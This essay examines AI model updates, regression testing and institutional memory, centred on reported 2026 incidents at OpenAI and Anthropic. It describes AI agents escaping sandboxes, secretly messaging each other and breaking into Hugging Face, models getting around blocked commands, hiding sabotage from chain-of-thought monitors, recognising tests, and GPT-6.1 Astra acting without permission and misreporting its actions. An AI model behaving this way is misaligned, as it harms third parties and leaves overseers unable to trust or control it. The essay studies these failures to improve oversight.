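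The effect of an update also depended on the instructions. On one set of queries, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini reduced exact agreement with people from 55.8% to 35.6% under one set of instructions, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% under another. A pharmacy that had written its system prompt for the old version would therefore need to run its own tests. Developers also often use one model to grade another, and replacing the grader can change a test score even if the model under test is the same.

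*McNemar's test*, a statistical method from 1947, can show whether an improvement like the one in the table is more than luck. It ignores the prompts on which the result stayed the same and looks only at the 600 that changed. If the two versions were equally reliable, about 300 would have changed in each direction. The statistic is

(350 − 250)² / (350 + 250) ≈ 16.7.

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and one as high as 16.7 about once in 22,000 comparisons. The new version is therefore almost certainly better on average, at least on prompts like these. But the test gives a fixed spelling mistake the same weight as a new piece of dangerous advice.

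A developer can look for such trade-offs by testing each subject separately. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 prompts concern blood thinners, and the new version repairs 3 failures among them but introduces 15. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the new version is probably worse on this subject. A developer that checks a hundred subjects could easily find one such result by chance, so it should confirm the result with new prompts.

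Some flips between right and wrong answers aren't caused by the new weights, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose the old version gets 1,000 of the prompts wrong half the time and never fails the rest. If the developer runs that version twice, it will fail about 500 prompts each time, but about 250 will flip from right to wrong and another 250 from wrong to right. Comparing the two runs shows how many flips to expect from chance.

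Developers can also try to prevent negative flips. Yan and colleagues trained a new image classifier to stay close to the old one, especially on images the old one had classified correctly. This cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% and left the overall error rate almost unchanged. Sheng and Lu tried to predict which questions would flip, so that a service could send those questions to the old model. No single warning sign worked for every task and every update, and the method requires keeping the old version running.

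### Tests built from real conversations

A collection of old failures can't show how often a new version will fail in ordinary use, partly because it includes only prompts that an earlier version failed. Suppose every prompt in a group has a 30% chance of getting a dangerous answer. Staff run each one once on the old version and keep those that fail. If they run the same version again on the prompts they kept, it will pass about 70% of them and appear greatly improved. A new version that was no better would also pass about 70%. A fair comparison needs fresh runs of both versions, preferably on prompts chosen without regard to whether either version had failed them.

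Replaying recent conversations with the new version avoids much of this bias. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast of how often a misbehaviour would occur was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000 messages, the forecast would typically be about 7 or 15. That is accurate enough to plan for many problems, but some forecasts were wrong by a much larger factor.

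The method did less well when compared with simply assuming that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it was in the previous version. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that the simulation was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of 20 misbehaviours and no better on average. Among the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate for 8. It is therefore most useful when an update has substantially changed how common a misbehaviour is, but a developer doesn't know beforehand when that is the case.

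The researchers also checked whether replayed conversations could reveal a problem nobody had thought to test for. In hindsight, an automated search of GPT-5.1's replies would have discovered before release that the model was misusing a web browser as a calculator. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the fault was fairly common.

Coding agents are harder to simulate because they change files and contact other services, and letting an untested model do that for real is risky. OpenAI used another model to simulate the responses of the agent's tools. At first, a model acting as judge mistook the simulated run for the real one in only 11.6% of comparisons. After OpenAI gave the simulator extra information, such as a copy of the original files and a database of past responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

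OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure misbehaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The method also replays only one reply at a time, and people may start asking different questions once a more capable model is available. For rare problems, Williams and colleagues suggest choosing riskier conversations and correcting the estimate for that choice. For example, a random sample of a million conversations might contain only 20 about blood thinners and painkillers, while a search could find 2,000.

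### Why passing a test may prove little

If test questions leak into the training data, a model can pass by learning the answers. A developer can check for this by comparing the model's scores on the old variants and on newly written ones. If a model passes 99% of the old blood thinner questions but 80% of the new ones, it probably learned some of the old answers during training. The safest questions are those written after training ends. OpenAI wrote two of its tests after Astra had finished training. In one, a safety program had just blocked an agent's command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, and Astra in none. In the other, the agent met a barrier such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%.

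A model can also pass a test based on one incident and fail in a similar situation. Astra left the planted flags alone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it in a different scenario, in which an agent working on a difficult hacking exercise finds that someone seems to have left internet access on. All the outside systems were simulated. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra took malicious action against targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to slip harmful code into open-source projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

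AISI's result is hard to interpret because Astra often considered that the situation might be a simulation, which it was. It may have attacked only because it thought nobody could be hurt. The opposite error is just as possible in other tests, where a model behaves well because it thinks someone is watching.

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the records from conventional tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, so it could hardly distinguish the replays from real use. This is a good reason to prefer replayed conversations where they are available, although a model that recognises a test when asked may not behave differently because of it.

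In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, remarks about being tested appeared in Astra's written reasoning in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning contained such a remark, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such remarks in 50.6% of Astra's runs at the highest reasoning setting, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model.

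### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to get access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The same day, OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol.

Monitors read a model's *chain of thought*, the working notes it writes before it answers, for signs of deception or sabotage. This is harder with Astra, which tends to write shorter notes that reveal less and can control their content much better than Sol can. Among notes of similar length, Astra followed instructions about how to write them 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

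When OpenAI instructed Astra to hide an act of sabotage, the model sometimes avoided triggering the alerts that summon the security team. A more sensitive monitor that could read the whole record, including the model's actions, caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning in ordinary text.

OpenAI justified the release mainly by Astra's better behaviour. It pointed out that most of the worrying results came from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions. For example, in 54,218 replayed coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73.

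That comparison is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI judged misbehaviour in these tasks from the chain of thought. If Astra's chain of thought reveals less, a monitor will find fewer problems even if the model behaves no better. If, hypothetically, the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious cases but only 40% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra. OpenAI's results on blocked commands and planted flags don't have this weakness, since they concern what the model did. But a decline in monitorability makes part of the evidence for better behaviour less reliable, so a developer shouldn't simply weigh the decline against the improvement.

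Astra also regressed in some areas. OpenAI disclosed that Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Astra was more likely than Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks in the AISI scenario. OpenAI's summary of the AISI findings in its card gave figures for Astra but not for the older models, so readers on 3 September could not tell that Astra had done worse than they had.

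OpenAI did not fully explain why monitoring had become harder. It was still looking for the cause of Astra's greater control over its notes, but was "quite confident" that changes to the network's design were not responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of *looped* layers, which let a network process the same material repeatedly before it writes anything. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

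OpenAI promised not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that a model was well behaved, but it gave no number for the limit. Publishing the results was valuable because outsiders can now question the decision. Without the number, though, they can't judge how close Astra came to the limit or whether a later model has crossed it.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

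Less than four weeks later, OpenAI decided not to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done.

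GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than earlier models, which sometimes gave up when a task became difficult. But it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools unsafely, and gave inaccurate accounts of its actions. According to Mint, OpenAI had to choose between persistence and avoiding unauthorised behaviour. A single average score could have hidden these problems, since a model that finishes more tasks will score better on many tests.

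OpenAI disclosed much less about this model than about the one it released. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations that the original report did not name. None of these articles gives a score or a release threshold, or mentions whether anyone outside OpenAI had checked the results. Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, so other companies may learn less from a model that fails its tests than from one that passes.

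Even so, this is the best public evidence that a regression in behaviour can stop a launch at OpenAI. In August the company had released an updated GPT-5.6 Sol despite worse results on simulated conversations about self-harm. It is unclear whether it stopped the later launch because its standards had risen, because the September results were much worse, or because a summer of security incidents had made another risky release unattractive. A published threshold would have made the reason easier to determine.

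### Approving changes in advance

An outside audit of the January version of an AI system does not establish much about the April version. In *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025), experts describe how AI systems change by accident, through updates or by design, and why certificates can lose their validity as a result. The paper cites Instacart, a grocery delivery service whose system for suggesting replacement products had passed an assessment. When shopping habits changed in March 2020, the system's accuracy fell from 93% to 61%. The interviews took place in 2022, before chatbots became widespread, but frequent new versions make the problem worse.

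Some auditors deal with this by starting again after every change, which would be expensive for a chatbot whose prompt changes every few weeks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, instead lets manufacturers use a *predetermined change control plan* to seek approval for certain future changes at the same time as the device. Congress explicitly authorized this in 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

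A plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then release those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. For example, a company that sells software for finding bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner. The plan could require the new version to detect at least 95% of bleeds on a fixed set of scans. Under the plan, the company could not release a version that detected only 94%, even if it were faster. The plan could also limit negative flips by allowing the new version to miss no more than 1% of the bleeds that the old one found.

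This works because the software has one purpose and experts can list the changes they expect. A general-purpose model writes code, discusses illnesses and keeps people company, and a new version may behave differently in all of these roles. OpenAI still can't explain Astra's control over its own reasoning, so it could hardly have described that control in a plan. To cover every new model, a plan would have to be so vague that it allowed almost any change, since a precise one would rarely cover the next release.

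A regulator could instead approve the release process. The developer would commit to a permanent set of tests for known failures, a limit on new failures in dangerous subjects, and a named person who decides what happens when a version exceeds the limit. This would have answered several questions that OpenAI left open in September. New capabilities would still need a separate review, because tests for old failures can't show whether a model has become dangerous in a new way.

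The FDA's approach fits a narrower product much better, even one built on a general-purpose model. A pharmacy could get approval for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, along with a plan for switching to a new model version if that version passes the blood thinner questions and several thousand others. If the new version failed, the pharmacy could keep the old one only until the developer retired it. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before it retires a model. The pharmacy might not find another model that passes in that time, so its plan should also cover switching the chatbot off.

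## How developers keep or lose the lessons of past failures

Suppose the developer of the medication chatbot adds the blood thinner questions to its release tests in July 2027. By 2029, the engineer who wrote them has left, and every recent version has passed them. A new employee proposes deleting them to speed up releases. Whether the company keeps the questions depends on its *institutional memory*, which is what it retains of past events in its records, tests, rules and staff. Losing this memory is part of the decay that Nguyen and colleagues call diachronic erosion.

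### What carries a lesson forward

A *post-mortem* is a written review of a failure that covers what happened, when people noticed, why the existing checks missed it and what the organisation will change. Many software companies promise not to punish staff for honest mistakes they describe in a post-mortem, because people who fear punishment leave things out.

A post-mortem has no effect until somebody acts on it, so each action needs an owner, a deadline and a test of whether it is finished. "Improve medical safety" has none of these. A better entry would name the engineer who will add 20 questions about blood thinners to the release tests by 31 July. It would count as finished only when a model that fails those questions can't be released. Someone also has to follow up on unfinished actions. If a post-mortem lists ten actions and each independently has a 90% chance of being finished before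 the next release, the chance that all ten are finished is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

A rule that blocks a release is more durable than advice because it still applies when everyone is in a hurry. But people can delete a rule, and they are more likely to do so if it is slow, always gives the same result and has no obvious purpose. If the blood thinner test linked to the post-mortem, the new colleague would learn from it that a patient had ended up in hospital. An employee who worked on the complaint can do more than the link can, because they might recognise the same fault in a question about a herbal remedy, which the test doesn't cover.

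### Repairing a fault and changing a practice

In *Double Loop Learning in Organizations* (1977), the management theorist Chris Argyris distinguished two ways of responding to an error. In *single-loop learning*, an organization corrects the error but keeps the underlying policy, much as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room is cold. In *double-loop learning*, the organization also questions the policy, like a person asking whether the thermostat is set to the right temperature.

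Retraining the chatbot on blood thinners would be single-loop learning. For double-loop learning, the company would have to ask why it released a chatbot that discusses medicines without having a pharmacist check its answers, and it might then change its release process.

Argyris thought organisations were bad at questioning their policies, partly because bad news embarrasses people. His example was a company that lost more than $100 million on a product. At least five employees knew the product was a failure six years before the company stopped making it, but middle managers softened the reports before passing them to their superiors.

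The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a different obstacle in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights. Each time they analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and flew again, until they came to expect damage. Vaughan called this *normalisation of deviance*. Most of the people involved were following the rules and did not think they were being reckless, which makes the pattern hard to notice from inside. The lesson did not last, despite the fame of the disaster and an official inquiry. NASA treated falling pieces of foam in much the same way for years before it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003.

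### OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026

OpenAI has published enough about its agents' break-ins to test both ideas. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, back to the spring. Agents in training worked in *sandboxes*, computing environments meant to isolate them. In May some of them began leaving messages for one another through a shared internal service, and later they used that service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access around 26 May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a test of hacking ability in which agents were exchanging messages, and advised that there was no need to stop the test.

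The agents' activity knocked out the service on 4 July. Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it, so they closed the route they knew about, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents were online again the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI received the alert that led it to connect the attack to its own agents a day later.

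After the attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company held back its largest planned run until 28 August, when the new security requirements were in place. The next incident came 23 days later.

On 20 September, an agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues. When its search tool didn't help, it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *OpenAI又停训了* (2026) reports that the most serious alert went off about 12 minutes after the chatbot's first reply, and that a person was checking it three minutes later. The mechanism that should have stopped the run automatically failed. Staff were unsure whether the run had ended, and it took two and a half hours for someone to stop it by hand.

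| Incident | Cause OpenAI gave | Change it made or announced | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| **May and June:** agents exchange messages and get online | Flaws in a shared service; early warnings did not lead to a wider response | None before the outage; staff let a test continue | Agents took over the service |
| **26 June to 5 July:** agents control the service | A software flaw and shared login details | Closed the known route, removed the shared login, rebuilt the service | Agents were online again on 8 July |
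| **8 to 13 July:** attack on Hugging Face | Cheating on very hard tasks, unauthorised messages, missing safeguards, slow escalation | Stricter isolation, more monitoring, clearer authority to stop a run, a two-week pause | An agent got online on 20 September |
| **20 September:** agent reaches an outside chatbot | A gap in network restrictions | Paused tool use by its most capable models, repaired the gap, attacked its own defences | Training resumed on 1 October |

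### Whether the warnings had come to seem ordinary

Vaughan's theory fits the decision of 27 June best. The staff on call knew that agents were sending each other messages and probing the network, and they let the test continue. OpenAI's technical report helps explain why this might not have alarmed them. It describes *reward hacking* as a common, long-standing problem, and most examples are as mild as finding an answer on a public website. Developers sometimes want an agent to find a shortcut. People who see hundreds of harmless shortcuts can easily mistake a dangerous one for another harmless one.

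The theory fits the July restart less well. The staff on call had identified the messages eight days earlier, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know about them or understand their significance, so they could not have grown used to the warning. This looks more like Argyris's company, where the knowledge existed but did not reach the people who could act on it, though there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI softened the news. The sequence also took about two months, while NASA's engineers had years to get used to damaged seals.

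Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that the company "missed and failed to act on". Missing a warning and failing to act on one need different remedies. More sensitive monitoring helps staff notice warnings, but it would not have changed the decision of the staff who saw the alert in June. They needed a rule for when to stop a test and the authority to stop it.

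### How deep the changes went

The repair in early July was single-loop learning. OpenAI closed a hole and restarted the tests without asking why agents kept looking for holes. Part of the answer was in the test itself. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was therefore about

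(93 / 198) / (7 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. Agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to start probing the sandbox.

OpenAI also already had safeguards that would have helped. The people who protected its customers had learned to use them, but the company had not applied that lesson to its own research. Customers use OpenAI's models with standing instructions, filters and a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI left these out of the test because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test by a factor of more than 100.

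In August, OpenAI announced deeper changes. Monitors must now read the agents' reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI is also adjusting its reward signals so that an agent scores well for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, which addresses the reason agents looked for a way out. It also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

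The "Changes made" section of the technical report includes tools that OpenAI was still developing, such as one for shutting down tests across the whole company. The published plan gives no individual owners or completion dates. An internal version may include them, but outsiders can't tell which actions OpenAI had finished when it restarted the large run on 28 August.

It is also hard to say how much of this was a response to the attack. OpenAI told Axios on 7 August that it was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, because it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI would probably have needed better security for Astra even if no agent had attacked Hugging Face.

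The new monitoring will remain expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that it adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the models. Once memories of July have faded, somebody under pressure to save money will notice that figure, just as the new colleague noticed the slow blood thinner test.

### What a second escape can show

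The September incident could mean that OpenAI had failed to learn from July, that it was now catching incidents it would once have missed, or that its models had become better at getting out. A simple count of incidents can't separate these explanations, because

incidents found = number of runs × incidents per run × share detected.

Suppose a company runs its agents a million times in one quarter. Four runs lead to incidents, and the company detects one of them. The next quarter it runs them two million times at half the incident rate, so there are again four incidents, but it now detects three. Its agents have become safer per run and its monitoring has improved, yet the public sees three times as many incidents.

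OpenAI's detection had improved. In July, agents had internet access for 11 days before an alert exposed them, compared with about 15 minutes in September. OpenAI also searched its old records and found some of the incidents it disclosed in September, including the one involving Australia's Medicare portal, which had happened months earlier. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). But the new monitoring had gaps. 机器之心 reports that agents had tried the September route before, that OpenAI's monitors had rated some of these attempts too low, and that a system meant to catch such traffic did not cover this training environment.

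Greater model capability is a less convincing explanation for the September incident, because the agent got out through a configuration error that a human tester could also have found. In July, agents had combined several previously unknown software flaws, so greater capability probably mattered more.

OpenAI's failure to stop the run is the best evidence that it had not fully learned the lesson. Under its August rule, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The run continued for five times as long. The delay was not caused by any unusual ability of the agent, and a practice drill might have revealed the problem. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case relied on the assumptions that the model could not reach the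 live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

In OpenAI's defence, the training run was already penalising this kind of behaviour, and a model still in training has not finished learning what to avoid, which is why the sandbox and the shutdown mechanism exist. OpenAI also reacted more strongly than it had in early July. It decided not to resume training that model, paused other work, and within days shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

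OpenAI could provide better evidence by running the same monitor over its logs from before and after August to see whether incidents per run had fallen. It could test July's model in September's sandbox and a newer model in July's sandbox, to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the defences. It could also publish which of the August actions it had completed by 20 September.

OpenAI found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. However, it had improved those monitors using what it knew about the attack, so the result is weak evidence of how they would handle something new. When they did face something new in September, they were only partly successful. A period without observed failures would not settle the question either. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures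 does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

After the September escape, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, asked whether OpenAI would "slap a Band-Aid on this" or find the root cause, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*. OpenAI looked for other gaps by setting teams of agents to attack its research environments, and they found unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape. It repaired these and improved its shutdown systems before resuming training 11 days after pausing it. In a statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing, which does not rule out routes that are harder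 to exploit.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar problems. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from another company's test environment and broken into real organisations' systems. That is about one incident per 35,000 transcripts, so someone reading a small sample would probably have found none.

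After one company published a failure, its competitor Anthropic discovered that it had the same one. TWA missed the chance to learn this way in 1974, when its pilots never heard about another airline's near miss. However, Anthropic did not notice that its models had already broken into real systems until the other company's disclosure prompted it to look, and its first search missed a case.

In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compared these measures with OpenAI's. Both companies had stopped only some of their work. Like OpenAI's measures, the pause shows that the company took the problem seriously, but only later incidents, or their absence over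 many runs, could show whether Anthropic's new defences work.

### Fixing problems after they appear

David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, left after more than three years and criticised the company in an essay for *The Atlantic*, which Tom's Hardware summarises in *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Robinson wrote that OpenAI deals with safety problems as they emerge, which makes failures inevitable. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, which build in enough redundancy that a single broken part or human error doesn't cause a disaster. The September shutdown illustrates his point, because when the automatic mechanism failed, the backup was a group of people who were not sure whether it had worked.

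OpenAI calls its approach *iterative deployment*. It releases systems in stages, watches how people use them and corrects what goes wrong before releasing something more powerful. The case for this is strong with ordinary chatbots. Even careful testing before release usually misses rare faults. Users noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy within days, and OpenAI later added a test for it. Gradual release also gives everyone else time to adapt, which they would not have if a company worked in secret for years and then released a far more capable system.

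But iterative deployment works only if failures are visible, limited and reversible. The flattery met all three conditions, at least for most users. The person who received the blood thinner advice couldn't see that it was wrong, and her bleeding can't be undone. Robinson is most worried about an irreversible loss of control over AI systems, from which nobody could learn in time. Gradual release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face either, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

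Robinson's comparison also has a weakness. The aviation and nuclear industries learned much of what they know from disasters, and their engineers understand how a valve or a wing fails far better than anyone understands a new model. An AI developer can't list every failure in advance, but it can decide which failures it must not discover by experience and build several independent barriers against them. Learning from use seems reasonable for the rest, as long as the developer does learn.

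### Promises that change between versions

Companies revise their safety commitments almost as often as their models. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety rules, Anthropic used to pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in the version that took effect in February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

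The reasoning is that a company that stops alone may let less careful rivals take the lead. Rosenbacke and colleagues also describe how a developer that pauses alone may fall years behind its rivals without making anyone safer. An unconditional pledge might also convince nobody, and a company could argue that publishing what it would actually do is more honest.

Critics answer that the pledge mattered most when it would be hard to keep. Companies are most tempted to cut corners during a race, which is when the new condition releases Anthropic from its promise. Anthropic also judges for itself how far ahead it is. If every developer adopted the same condition, all those without a clear lead would have an excuse to continue, and nobody would stop.

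Events in August 2026 suggest that companies' written pledges are a poor guide to what they will do. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI, which was slowing its work on Astra, with Anthropic, which maintained that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. By the end of the month, Anthropic had disclosed a partial pause.

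A company that changes a promise may have learned that the old rule was unworkable, rather than forgotten the lesson behind it. Outsiders can judge which happened only if the company keeps the old version public, marks what it changed and gives its reasons. As with the deleted blood thinner test, if the company doesn't explain why the old rule existed, the next person to revise the new one will know even less.

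### Outside evaluators and audits

A company that assesses its own post-mortem has an incentive to conclude that it has learned from the failure. OpenAI therefore invited METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They accepted no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to its models.

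OpenAI named the search for solutions online as a main reason for the attack, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored. Many could already produce the required answer but expected the scorer to reject it. If METR is right, hiding the answers more carefully would not have stopped the agents.

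The investigation's most important limit for institutional memory was its scope. The investigators studied what the agents had done, but not OpenAI's response or planned repairs, and they were not asked to assess whether the company had learned from what happened. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR stated that, except where noted, nothing removed was important to its conclusions. METR also said that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but not its main conclusions.

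Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised permanent, employee-level access for outside evaluators. These *embedded evaluators* could follow up on a post-mortem months later, after a visiting team would have left. A pilot review earlier in the year was encouraging. METR and Redwood disclosed on 22 October that it had found several weaknesses at OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified this. Evaluators need to be able to check repairs as well as find faults.

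Evaluators also have no power to stop a company. They can only warn it or publish their findings, and a company that dislikes the warnings can end a voluntary arrangement. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose eventually giving an outside supervisor the authority to stop a run, first by contract and then by law. Until then, evaluators would be more useful if the company had to answer each warning in writing and let them publish the answer.

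Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, which a company can't simply cancel. But annual visits are infrequent for this industry. The first message appeared on the agents' board on 12 May, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened 60 days later, on 11 July. An auditor visiting on one random day of the year would have had about a 16% chance of being there during that period, and might not have noticed anything.

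An annual audit is better suited to checking whether a company kept its promises. The auditor could ask for evidence that each action in last year's post-mortems was completed, or for a written reason why it wasn't. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company should use its power to stop a system, or test that power with independent observers present, before anyone relies on it. An auditor could check this without paperwork by setting off a realistic, unannounced alarm during a training run and timing how long the staff on duty take to stop the run.
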